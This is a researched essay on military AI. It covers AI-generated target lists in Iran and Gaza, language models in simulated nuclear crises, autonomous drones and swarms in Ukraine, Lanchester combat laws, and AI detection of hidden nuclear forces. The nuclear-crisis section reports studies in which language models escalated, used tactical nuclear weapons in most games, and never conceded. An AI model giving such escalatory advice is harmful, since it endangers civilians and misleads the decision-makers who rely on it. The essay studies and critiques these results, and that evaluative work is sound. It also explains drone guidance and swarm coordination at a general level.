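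It is unclear whether software proposed the school as a target or merely processed an existing entry. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role unclear. The public doesn't know how many people looked at the target, for how long, or whether they had a recent picture. It also doesn't know how many of the other 13,000 targets rested on outdated records. If an outdated record led to a strike on an empty warehouse, few people would notice, so the known disasters are a poor guide to the error rate.

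Lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent said a general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the report in April. An official told KEYT that it had been delayed since then because failures going back years had to be examined. In mid-October, The Straits Times reported that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, though the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, a conclusion the White House rejected.

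### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza raises the separate problem of how much certainty commanders demand before they attack. According to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, a former Israeli chief of staff said one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. That is roughly 700 times as many, but the number of proposed targets doesn't show how many were valid.

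Lavender helps analysts search databases of suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers had sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

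If they are right, slower reviews might have changed little. Suppose an army lowers the confidence it requires to list someone as a militant from 95% to 80%. Even if the software's estimates are accurate, between one in twenty and one in five of the people this adds to the list will not be militants. Analysts who approve them have made no mistake, because the commander has already accepted that risk. Goldfarb and Lindsay would leave this kind of judgement to people, and AI lets an army apply one such judgement to thousands of people at once.

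### How AI could prevent mistakes

Defenders of military AI point out that people also make terrible mistakes when they ignore machines. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, argues that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and says people still decide what to strike.

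Software might also have caught the error in Minab. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts hope to connect the military's separate systems and check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps. A person would then review anything that looked wrong. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for reasons to remove a target by re-examining the intelligence behind it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

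Checks like these could give reviewers more time for the targets that need it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets rest on bad records, and software flags nine of those along with 50 sound ones. Twenty people working around the clock have 480 hours a day between them, which allows 29 minutes per target if they review all 1,000, but about eight hours per target if they review only the 59 flagged. The tenth bad target would then get no human review, so somebody should still check a sample of the unflagged targets.

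This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but a weaker one for using it to approve more of them. A headquarters could use the time AI saves for either. At Minab, according to the officials, the demand for a massive first strike took priority. The Pentagon could show whether AI reduces mistakes by publishing error rates for similar targets that staff reviewed with and without it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

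Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that results for one military AI tool may not hold for another. A language model that advises a president would fail in different ways from software that looks for launchers, and could do far more harm. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran several language models through simplified conflicts and found that they tended to escalate. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario greatly affected their answers.

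In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both sides announced their intentions and then simultaneously chose actions, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

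At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached the highest levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

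The last column overstates GPT-5.2's recklessness. The model reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves made the other side back down only a quarter of the time.

Time pressure seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It was cautious and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75% of games with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where all-out war is 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios. Still, a model that looks safe in unhurried tests might give quite different advice when a leader has an hour to decide.

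There are good reasons to doubt that the games predict the advice models would give real officials. The prompts gave the leaders personalities, including a risk-tolerant one, and at least one scenario told a player that its opportunity might not come again. The models may have been playing to win a game, whereas an official would more likely ask for options and their risks. Payne did not have people play the same games, so the results can't show whether they would have been more careful. With only 21 games across seven scenarios, chance could explain some of the differences between models.

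Sensitivity to framing is a problem for anyone using such advice, because the official who writes the prompt may influence the answer without realising it. The choice of language might also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English, and examines whether the cultural associations of another language can make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing of frontier models to decisions about nuclear proliferation and arms control.

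To find out how these models would affect real decisions, researchers would have to put officials through the same crisis with and without a model's advice. They could deliberately make some of the advice bad, as Kahn and colleagues did with the cadets, and see how often the officials followed it.

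## Can autonomous weapons replace soldiers?

An army has a small number of officers who choose targets and many more people who watch the front, fire weapons, drive supplies and sit in trenches. A state that gave this second group's work to machines would need fewer recruits and have fewer people who could refuse its orders. The best evidence on how much of this work machines can do comes from Ukraine. By late 2026, drones there could steer themselves into a target, but a person usually still chose it. Robots were only starting to take over supply runs and positions on the ground.

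### Who picks the target and who steers

The first-person-view (FPV) drone, a typical weapon of the war in Ukraine, is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how crews can convert the drone into a bomber, a scout, a radio relay or a flying bomb by swapping a few parts. Ukrainian companies are also developing add-on software that recognises targets, navigates and steers the drone on its final approach.

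NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, outside Kyiv. A pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving. He selected the car on his screen and, when a red flash showed that the software had locked on, let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. The software can take over for the last 500 metres of a flight. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the drone.

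The TFL-1 is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the car and the software only steered the drone toward it. Drones can also work as a swarm, which is a group that shares out tasks among its members. Drones with separate pilots coordinate no better than their pilots do, although people often call any large number of drones a swarm.

| Type | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | What jamming does |
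|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A pilot | A pilot | Cuts off control, often just before the strike |
| Drone that guides itself in the last stretch | A pilot | Software | Little, once the software has locked on |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software | Little, unless it needs satellite navigation |
| Group that shares out tasks | People or software | Usually software | May split the group |

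### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A jammer drowns out a drone pilot's signal with radio noise. The drone is most vulnerable at the end of its flight, when it is close to the enemy's jammer and far from its pilot. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 10 km away, the jammer is 500 metres away, and both transmit with the same power, the noise reaches the drone about 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

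Most drones in Ukraine depended completely on this link when the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre visited in 2024, he said in a talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*. One solution is "pixel-lock", in which image software takes control before the drone comes within range of the jammers (NDU Press, 2026). The software then follows the patch of the picture that contains the target. Expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s, but in Ukraine it now fits on a cheap drone.

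Armies have other ways to counter jamming. According to The Strategist, Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Nobody can jam the cable, but it can snag, and the drone has to carry the whole spool. After Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network in 2026, it relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another. Both methods keep a pilot in control until the end, whereas a pilot who loses contact with a self-guided drone can't call it off if a child walks up to the target.

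Armies also want autonomy because every remotely piloted drone needs a pilot. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argued that the supply of operators and the threat of jamming limit how many such weapons a state can use, and that autonomous weapons could overcome both limits. Self-guidance in the last 500 metres mostly deals with jamming, but a pilot still has to fly the first 9.5 km of a 10 km flight.

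The TFL-1 module can reduce the number of pilots needed if it makes fewer drones miss. Its manufacturer, The Fourth Law, says it makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target (Defense One, 2026). If an ordinary drone hits one time in five, 100 hits take 500 flights. With a hit rate four times as high, they take 125, and a quarter of the pilots could do the job. Breaking Defense (2025) gave a similar figure of three or four times. The manufacturer has an interest in reporting a high number, and the gain must depend on the amount of jamming, since a good pilot with a clear signal would need much less help.

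### How a group coordinates without a central controller

One common way for drones to share out targets is an auction, which works roughly as follows:

- Each drone scores every target, using factors such as distance, battery charge and type of warhead, and sends its scores to the drones within radio range.
- Each drone keeps a list of the highest score it has received for each target, and passes the list on.
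- If another drone has a higher score for a target, the drone gives up that target and bids for its next choice.
- The bidding ends when the lists agree. If the enemy shoots down a drone and it falls silent, the others reopen the bidding for its target.

Such a group of drones has no leader for the enemy to destroy, but it doesn't always divide targets in the best way. Suppose drone A scores 9 for a launcher and 7 for a radar, while drone B scores 8 and 3. A wins the launcher and B takes the radar, for a total of 12. If they had swapped, the total would have been 15. The drones could find the swap by exchanging more rounds of messages, but a moving launcher may be gone by then.

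The drones also need radio to exchange messages. Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020), in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, studied a mesh of drones that communicate only with each other, so an enemy has no outside links to cut. The enemy could still try to jam the links between drones, but this is harder because drones a few hundred metres apart receive each other's signals much more strongly than they would receive a pilot's from 10 km away. If jamming does split the group, the two halves may attack the same target. Planners can limit this overlap by assigning each drone its own area before take-off, but the group then adapts less well to surprises.

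### How far Ukraine and Russia had gone by late 2026

Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, but published totals differ. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country made 10 million drones a year and wanted to reach 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, later said that Ukraine planned to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 and even more bombers and interceptors, which together would be well above Zelensky's total, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Ukraine makes far fewer long-range drones, about 300 a day according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

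Ukraine's defence ministry figures show rapid growth, but they count purchases, not production. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (UA.News, 2026) adds that the agency's orders for FPV drones, the kind soldiers use most at close range, were already 54% above those for all of 2025. The growth in FPV drones therefore looks much smaller than the headlines suggest.

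These totals don't show how many drones have AI. In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported that about 10,000 drones, or 0.5% of the total, had AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have it. If AI guidance makes a drone three or four times as likely to hit, raising the share to half would produce two to two and a half times as many hits from the same number of drones. The twelvefold increase in killing power that Breaking Defense projected would also require several times as many drones.

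AI guidance has spread since then. According to Trench Art, FPV drones got it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Konstantin Kryvolap, a Ukrainian aviation commentator, told 24 Kanal that he thinks all of Ukraine's long-range drones now have it, partly because Starlink doesn't work over Russia, so a pilot could hardly steer the final approach. Even if he is right, a drone that flies 1,500 km to an oil refinery can be attacking a target that someone chose before launch.

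There is much less evidence that software chooses targets. Bondar told Nover in March 2025 that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported in September 2026 that AI still could not fully replace the operator. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that drones might choose their own targets "some years in the future". Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

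Swarms are also mostly still in development. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of film from the war in Ukraine to train targeting models for swarms. Britain has signed a deal with Ukraine to get battlefield data for the same purpose. Russia also uses AI-enabled drones, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a CSIS report, describes Russia's efforts to build a domestic industry for them.

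Building these weapons doesn't require a frontier model. According to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), Ukrainian drones run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Nvidia chips roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. A lead in frontier AI therefore gives a state little advantage in guiding such drones, and an AI company could not ground them by refusing to supply its best model. Software that manages thousands of drones against an enemy who adapts might need much more capable AI.

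### American and Chinese programmes

The United States has good drone technology but has been slow to buy cheap drones in quantity. In November 2025, it sent one-way attack drones called LUCAS, which cost about $35,000 each, to the Middle East, according to National Security Journal. Under its Drone Dominance programme, the Pentagon placed an additional order for 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company. This is only one order, but at the rate Zelensky claims, Ukraine makes that many drones in about 70 minutes.

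The main obstacles are probably institutional rather than financial or technological. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, blames American institutions for the country's slow adaptation to military AI and compares its procurement with Ukraine's wartime system. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think the Pentagon would have to change its doctrine, training, personnel and culture to get the full benefit of drones. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory would predict such obstacles.

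China has the factories to make drones in very large numbers, but outsiders know little about how its forces would perform. The test in which one person controlled more than 200 drones is impressive if the state television report is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the drones chose targets, how they shared out tasks, or what would have happened under heavy jamming. Gupta and Reddie also describe a Chinese-made image dataset for training software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The dataset shows interest in automated targeting of ships, but not that China has a weapon that can do it.

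### When numbers beat quality

If machines replace crews, a state may be able to afford a much larger force. RAND's study of four competitions, as described by ScienceBlog, uses an imaginary air battle to test how much size matters. One side has 300 excellent autonomous fighters and the other has 950 simpler ones. Each excellent fighter is nine times as effective as a simpler one, but the larger force wins.

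The result comes from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let *E* be the number of excellent aircraft still flying and *C* the number of cheap ones. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. The cheap side loses aircraft at a rate of 9*kE* and the excellent side at a rate of *kC*, where *k* is the rate at which one cheap aircraft shoots down enemies. It follows that *C*² − 9*E*² stays constant throughout the battle.

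Under Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is the quality of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft. The cheap side starts with a strength of 950², or 902,500, and the excellent side with 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheap side wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference. Numbers are squared because each extra aircraft adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target.

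The margin is narrow, since the excellent fighters would win if they were eleven times as effective instead of nine. The simple aircraft must also all fight at once, so a swarm that can't coordinate its arrival may lose even if it has enough aircraft to win. If the simple aircraft arrived in two waves of 475, the excellent side would destroy both and have about 200 aircraft left.

The result reverses if the aircraft fight one at a time. The side with excellent aircraft would lose one for every nine it shot down, whatever the total numbers. Strength would then be quality multiplied by numbers, not by numbers squared, so the 300 excellent aircraft would be worth 2,700 cheap ones. The 300 would destroy all 950 cheap aircraft and lose about 106, leaving 194.

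*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct fire and this linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat, where only those at the front of a crowd can fight. A second linear law applies to indirect fire, such as artillery that shells an area without aiming at individual soldiers, so that extra soldiers there give the shells more to hit. Drones that fly one by one through a narrow gap in the air defences are closer to the first linear law, while a large group that can see and attack from all sides is closer to the square law.

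Whether a large force of simple aircraft is affordable also depends on which law applies. The RAND study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If that ratio applied here, the 950 simple aircraft would cost as much as 202 excellent ones, or two-thirds of the price of the force they beat. Under the linear law, the simple force would need more than 2,700 aircraft, at nearly twice the price of the excellent force. The RAND team also expects autonomous aircraft to save money after purchase, because an air force could store them for years like missiles and would not have to train pilots.

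The ninefold advantage comes from comparing Germany's Me 262 jet with the American P-51D propeller aircraft in 1945. RAND's researchers think this is about the largest advantage any side can expect against a sophisticated enemy. They may be right about current powers, but Aschenbrenner's argument for a decisive advantage assumes a technological gap far larger than any in 1945. If one side's aircraft were 100 times as effective, the other side would need ten times as many to match them, even under the square law.

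Real battles often fit neither law. *Characterising the Difference between Complex Adaptive and Conventional Combat Models* describes a naval battle whose outcome depended on which side caught the other's aircraft carriers by surprise, which steady attrition can't explain. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, argues that people know too little about how combat works to give such models a firm basis. Atherton's *U.S. Military Needs More Drones, Not Better Ones* describes an older study of American drones, which found that sensor quality mattered more than the number of drones and that three small drones together usually couldn't match one large Reaper, especially in fog or at night.

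In *Geek of the week*, an article on Lanchester, Davies ranks the factors that win an air campaign as "numbers, persistence and technical quality—probably in that order". This ranking is a reasonable guess when the two sides have similar technology and the larger force can use its greater numbers in combat.

### What still needs people

Drones have made it very dangerous to move in the open, but they haven't removed the need for infantry. Firsov says Russia still captures ground with infantry assaults. Assault groups could have dozens of people at the start of the full-scale war, but now they often have only a few. Someone has to search cellars, take prisoners and work out whether the people in a village are civilians.

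Defense One says that Ukraine's drones and ground robots can hold territory and even retake it. A robot with a machine gun could stop soldiers from crossing a road for days without getting hungry or tired, but somebody would have to repair it and supply it with ammunition and fresh batteries. As of June, according to Defense One, people fully controlled the robots that carried supplies and evacuated the wounded.

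By October, this had begun to change. *93% of route without operator* reports that a supply robot of Ukraine's Lava regiment drove itself for all but 1.4 km of a 20-km route, which the regiment calls the first such mission in combat. Another vehicle had first driven the route and scanned it with lasers to build a 3D model. The supply robot used cameras to find the road and avoid obstacles. The regiment wants one person to supervise several vehicles. If each needs a human driver for 7% of its route, one person could handle at most 14, and far fewer if several got stuck at once. A new shell crater could also make the 3D model out of date.

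Both sides in Ukraine know that drones depend on people behind the front. Ukraine builds some of its medium-range drones specifically to kill Russian drone crews and hit supply and command centres. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* also describes support staff behind the lines as high-value targets. An army that replaces all its soldiers in the trenches with robots can therefore still run out of people if it loses the technicians who prepare its drones.

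### Armies short of recruits, and rulers who fear refusal

Drones help a state that is short of soldiers mainly by letting it use different people. Someone too old or too badly injured to carry a machine gun can still pilot an FPV drone, and the workers who build drones don't have to be in the army or even in the country. Denmark, for example, may build Ukrainian drones on its own territory. Early in 2025, Russia was losing 1,200 to 1,300 soldiers a day, killed and wounded, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. A state that can lose machines instead of soldiers at that rate can fight for much longer than its population would otherwise allow, though an enemy with more factories could do the same.

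*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that leaders will start wars more readily if they can use autonomous weapons and expect none of their own soldiers to die. There is a little evidence against this. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that the use of robots had no significant effect on whether Russians supported a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments influenced them most. However, people may react differently to real deaths than to a survey scenario, and leaders may care about losses for reasons other than public opinion.

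A ruler who uses current drones still depends on people who can refuse orders. A pilot picks each target, a crew launches the drone, and mechanics keep it working. If one operator could supervise ten armed robots, a force of 500 robots would need 50 operators instead of 500. The ruler could choose those 50 for their loyalty and watch them closely. They would also be far from the people they were told to attack, so they would not hear appeals like the one in Seoul, where a soldier backed down when a woman asked whether he was ashamed.

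Controlling a crowd requires different abilities from destroying a vehicle. An FPV drone can kill a protester or frighten others into going home, but it can't arrest anyone, search a flat or guard a prison. A ruler willing to kill large numbers of people might manage without those abilities for a while, but one who wanted to keep shops open and collect taxes would still need police.

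## Can AI detect hidden forces and foreign attacks?

A drone or missile is only useful against a target that somebody has found. Governments already collect far more images, radio signals and text than their analysts can review. One analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of images from the satellite company Maxar, so keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts. AI can do the initial review, and it works well on things left in the open. Finding what a capable enemy has hidden is much harder, such as the mobile missiles and submarines that nuclear powers keep for retaliation.

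### How separate detections become a track

Suppose a radar satellite picks out a long vehicle near a missile base at 10:00, and another satellite picks up a radio signal 15 km away at 10:20. Tracking software goes through a loop:

- It predicts where the vehicle could be by now. At 60 km/h, it could be up to 20 km away.
- It checks which new detections fit the prediction. The radio signal does, but so do several ordinary lorries.
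- It scores each possible match by size, speed and direction.
- It takes the best match as the vehicle's new position and starts again.

The result is a track, a record of one object's movements. If the vehicle goes undetected for an hour, it could be anywhere within 60 km, and the software may resume the track with the wrong lorry.

Several sensors together can also identify the vehicle. Suppose one in 1,000 long vehicles in the area is a missile launcher. If the vehicle's radar shape is 20 times as common among launchers as among other long vehicles, the probability that it is a launcher rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If it also came out of a military tunnel and sent a military radio signal, and each of these is ten times as common among launchers, the probability rises to about 67%. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent. An enemy could defeat this method by sending ordinary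 lorries through the tunnel with military radios switched on.

Warning of an attack also depends on combining weak signs. Cancelled leave, fuel convoys and extra blood at field hospitals each mean little, because they also occur during exercises, but together they may point to an attack. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes American experiments with software that looks for such patterns, for example to detect an invasion force gathering at a border. Another American project tries to predict North Korean missile launches.

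Because attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system can produce far more false alarms than real warnings. Suppose a system detects every attack being prepared but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If a real attack comes once in 20 years, the system will produce about 73 false alarms for each real one. It could still help analysts decide where to look, but no government could mobilise its army for every alarm.

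### The case that hiding is getting harder

Nuclear states protect their missiles by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is weakening both protections. Silos don't move, so the main threat to them is accurate warheads. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculates that two American warheads had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now.

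Better sensors, and computers that can process their data, threaten hidden missiles. Drones can circle outside a country's airspace for long periods, and ground sensors can pick up the vibration, sound or radiation of a passing vehicle. Years of surveillance also reveal patterns, such as which roads the launchers usually take. Press objects that sceptics test each new sensor by itself and conclude that it can't find a submarine, when a navy would use many kinds together at places submarines have to pass.

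The Cold War offers some evidence that submarines can be tracked. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and Press writes that the United States was at times following all of them. He warns that submarines are "fail-deadly," meaning that a breakthrough in detection could expose a whole fleet without its owner noticing.

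Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, draw a different lesson from the same history. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States tracked Soviet submarines better than people usually acknowledge, but never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union. He and Press could both be right, because an attack on every submarine at sea would still have left Soviet missiles on land.

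*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let a state find all of a rival's hidden forces by the mid-2030s. According to the paper, the obstacle has been cost rather than physics. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading state might build military equipment for a tenth of today's cost. It could then afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, and underwater drones to follow them, though nobody has tested such a system.

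### What satellites and sonar can't do

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. According to Fetter and Sankaran, those conditions hold over land about 30% of the time. They also checked the weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for less than 1% of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but continuous coverage takes many satellites. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that watching an area 75% of the time in enough detail would take 88 radar satellites, at about $1 billion each. Commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million, but each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground, so replacing one large satellite would still cost $500 million to $1 billion before launch costs. Pimpale expects costs to fall tenfold, which would make a real difference on land.

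AI would make less difference at sea. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and growing commercial traffic adds noise.

Satellites might instead detect a submarine by its wake. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves 10 to 20 cm high, which radar might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. But a missile submarine on patrol can move slowly and stay deep. Fetter and Sankaran write that it raises no detectable waves at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres. Pimpale says lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres, though only in clear weather.

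AI can combine faint sonar, magnetic and radar readings that mean nothing separately, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. It might help invent a better sensor, which is why Winter-Levy and Lalwani are much less sure of their conclusion if AI progress becomes very fast. At a slower pace, they expect each advance in detection to meet a countermeasure.

The attacker also has to hit the launchers it finds. Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher moving at 40 km/h can get 20 km away in half an hour. AI can give the attacker a more recent position but can't shorten the flight. The United States doesn't let its nuclear missiles receive new targets after launch, partly because an enemy might tamper with the signal. The attacker could instead bombard everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen warheads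 for a launcher confined to one road, and several dozen if it can use other roads or leave them. At three dozen each, 50 launchers would take 1,800 warheads.

### Why finding nearly all of them is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 50 nuclear launchers. If each attempt is independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Destroying 95% of the enemy's launchers would be a major success in a conventional war, but here two or three launchers would survive on average, and each could destroy a city.

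| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 5 | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Better detection threatens small nuclear forces much more than large ones. Britain's only nuclear weapons are on its submarines, and usually one submarine is on patrol, so an enemy might need to find only that one and destroy the others in port. Cutting off its communications with London might not prevent retaliation, because the captain carries a letter from the prime minister that may order it.

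Failures may not be independent, however. Suppose the attacker's software works perfectly 95% of the time but otherwise mistakes every launcher for something else, perhaps because the enemy has repainted them all. The attack would then destroy all 50 launchers 95% of the time and none the other 5%. The average number of survivors is the same as before, but the attacker now faces a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear reply.

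Missile defence could stop some of the missiles fired by surviving launchers. If each launcher fired one missile and the defence stopped 80% of them, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 8% to about 61%. Press therefore thinks that sensors, accuracy and missile defence are more dangerous together than alone. But the calculation assumes that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, and a defence that stopped 80% of those would let 40 through.

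The attacker would also have to trust its software without a realistic test. Even if the software found the launcher in all 100 trials, the attacker could rule out only miss rates above about 3% by the usual statistical standard. With a 3% miss rate, the chance of finding all 50 launchers would be 22%. And the trials would take place in peacetime, when the enemy might be holding back its best tricks.

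Nuclear strategists disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Press describes optimists who think a small chance of losing a few cities would stop almost anyone, and pessimists who point out that deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate leader during a war. The threat of retaliation should deter even an enraged or desperate leader if the attack has an 8% chance of success, but it might not if the chance is 61%.

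### How AI could help the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may improve deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so help preserve nuclear deterrence. Burdette and his colleagues advise using AI for deception, which suggests that they also expect hiding to remain possible.

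Countries can hide missile launchers in many ways without AI, such as stretching netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked exactly like the hundreds of thousands of articulated lorries on its roads. Fetter and Sankaran think the two could not have been told apart even in the best satellite pictures. AI would add convincing fake signals. Fetter and Sankaran also suggest a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one, each sending AI-generated traffic. If 50 launchers each had ten decoys, an attacker that couldn't rule out any of the decoys would have to destroy 550 targets instead of 50.

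AI can also be easy to fool. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, expects its main use in war will be to "find and fool", because it is excellent at picking objects out of clutter but unreliable when someone tries to mislead it. In one US Air Force experiment, developers trained a program to recognise a missile seen from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%. That program dates from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better at unfamiliar angles. But in a disarming attack, the false confidence would matter more than the error rate, because it might persuade a leader to order the attack.

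Press replies that early programs were easy to fool, but that AI is good at finding subtle patterns in noise and will improve with more data. For example, a dummy launcher may have the right shape but leave shallower tyre tracks than a real one. He also notes that even the sceptics expect governments to become less confident that their own missiles are safe.

The public evidence can't settle the argument because the most informative tests are secret. But a state that wants to disarm a large nuclear power has to see through almost every decoy, while the defender has to save only a few missiles. An army fighting a conventional war doesn't need to find everything, so better detection could make it much more powerful even if nuclear deterrence survives.

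### False alarms in a crisis

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. It gave the alert its highest level of confidence, according to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

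The United States guards against such errors by requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor before it launches its land-based missiles on warning of an attack. Satellites must detect the heat of the enemy's rockets, and radar must detect the warheads. If each system gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days. An AI system that combined the two feeds into a single judgement could remove this protection, because one software fault might affect both.

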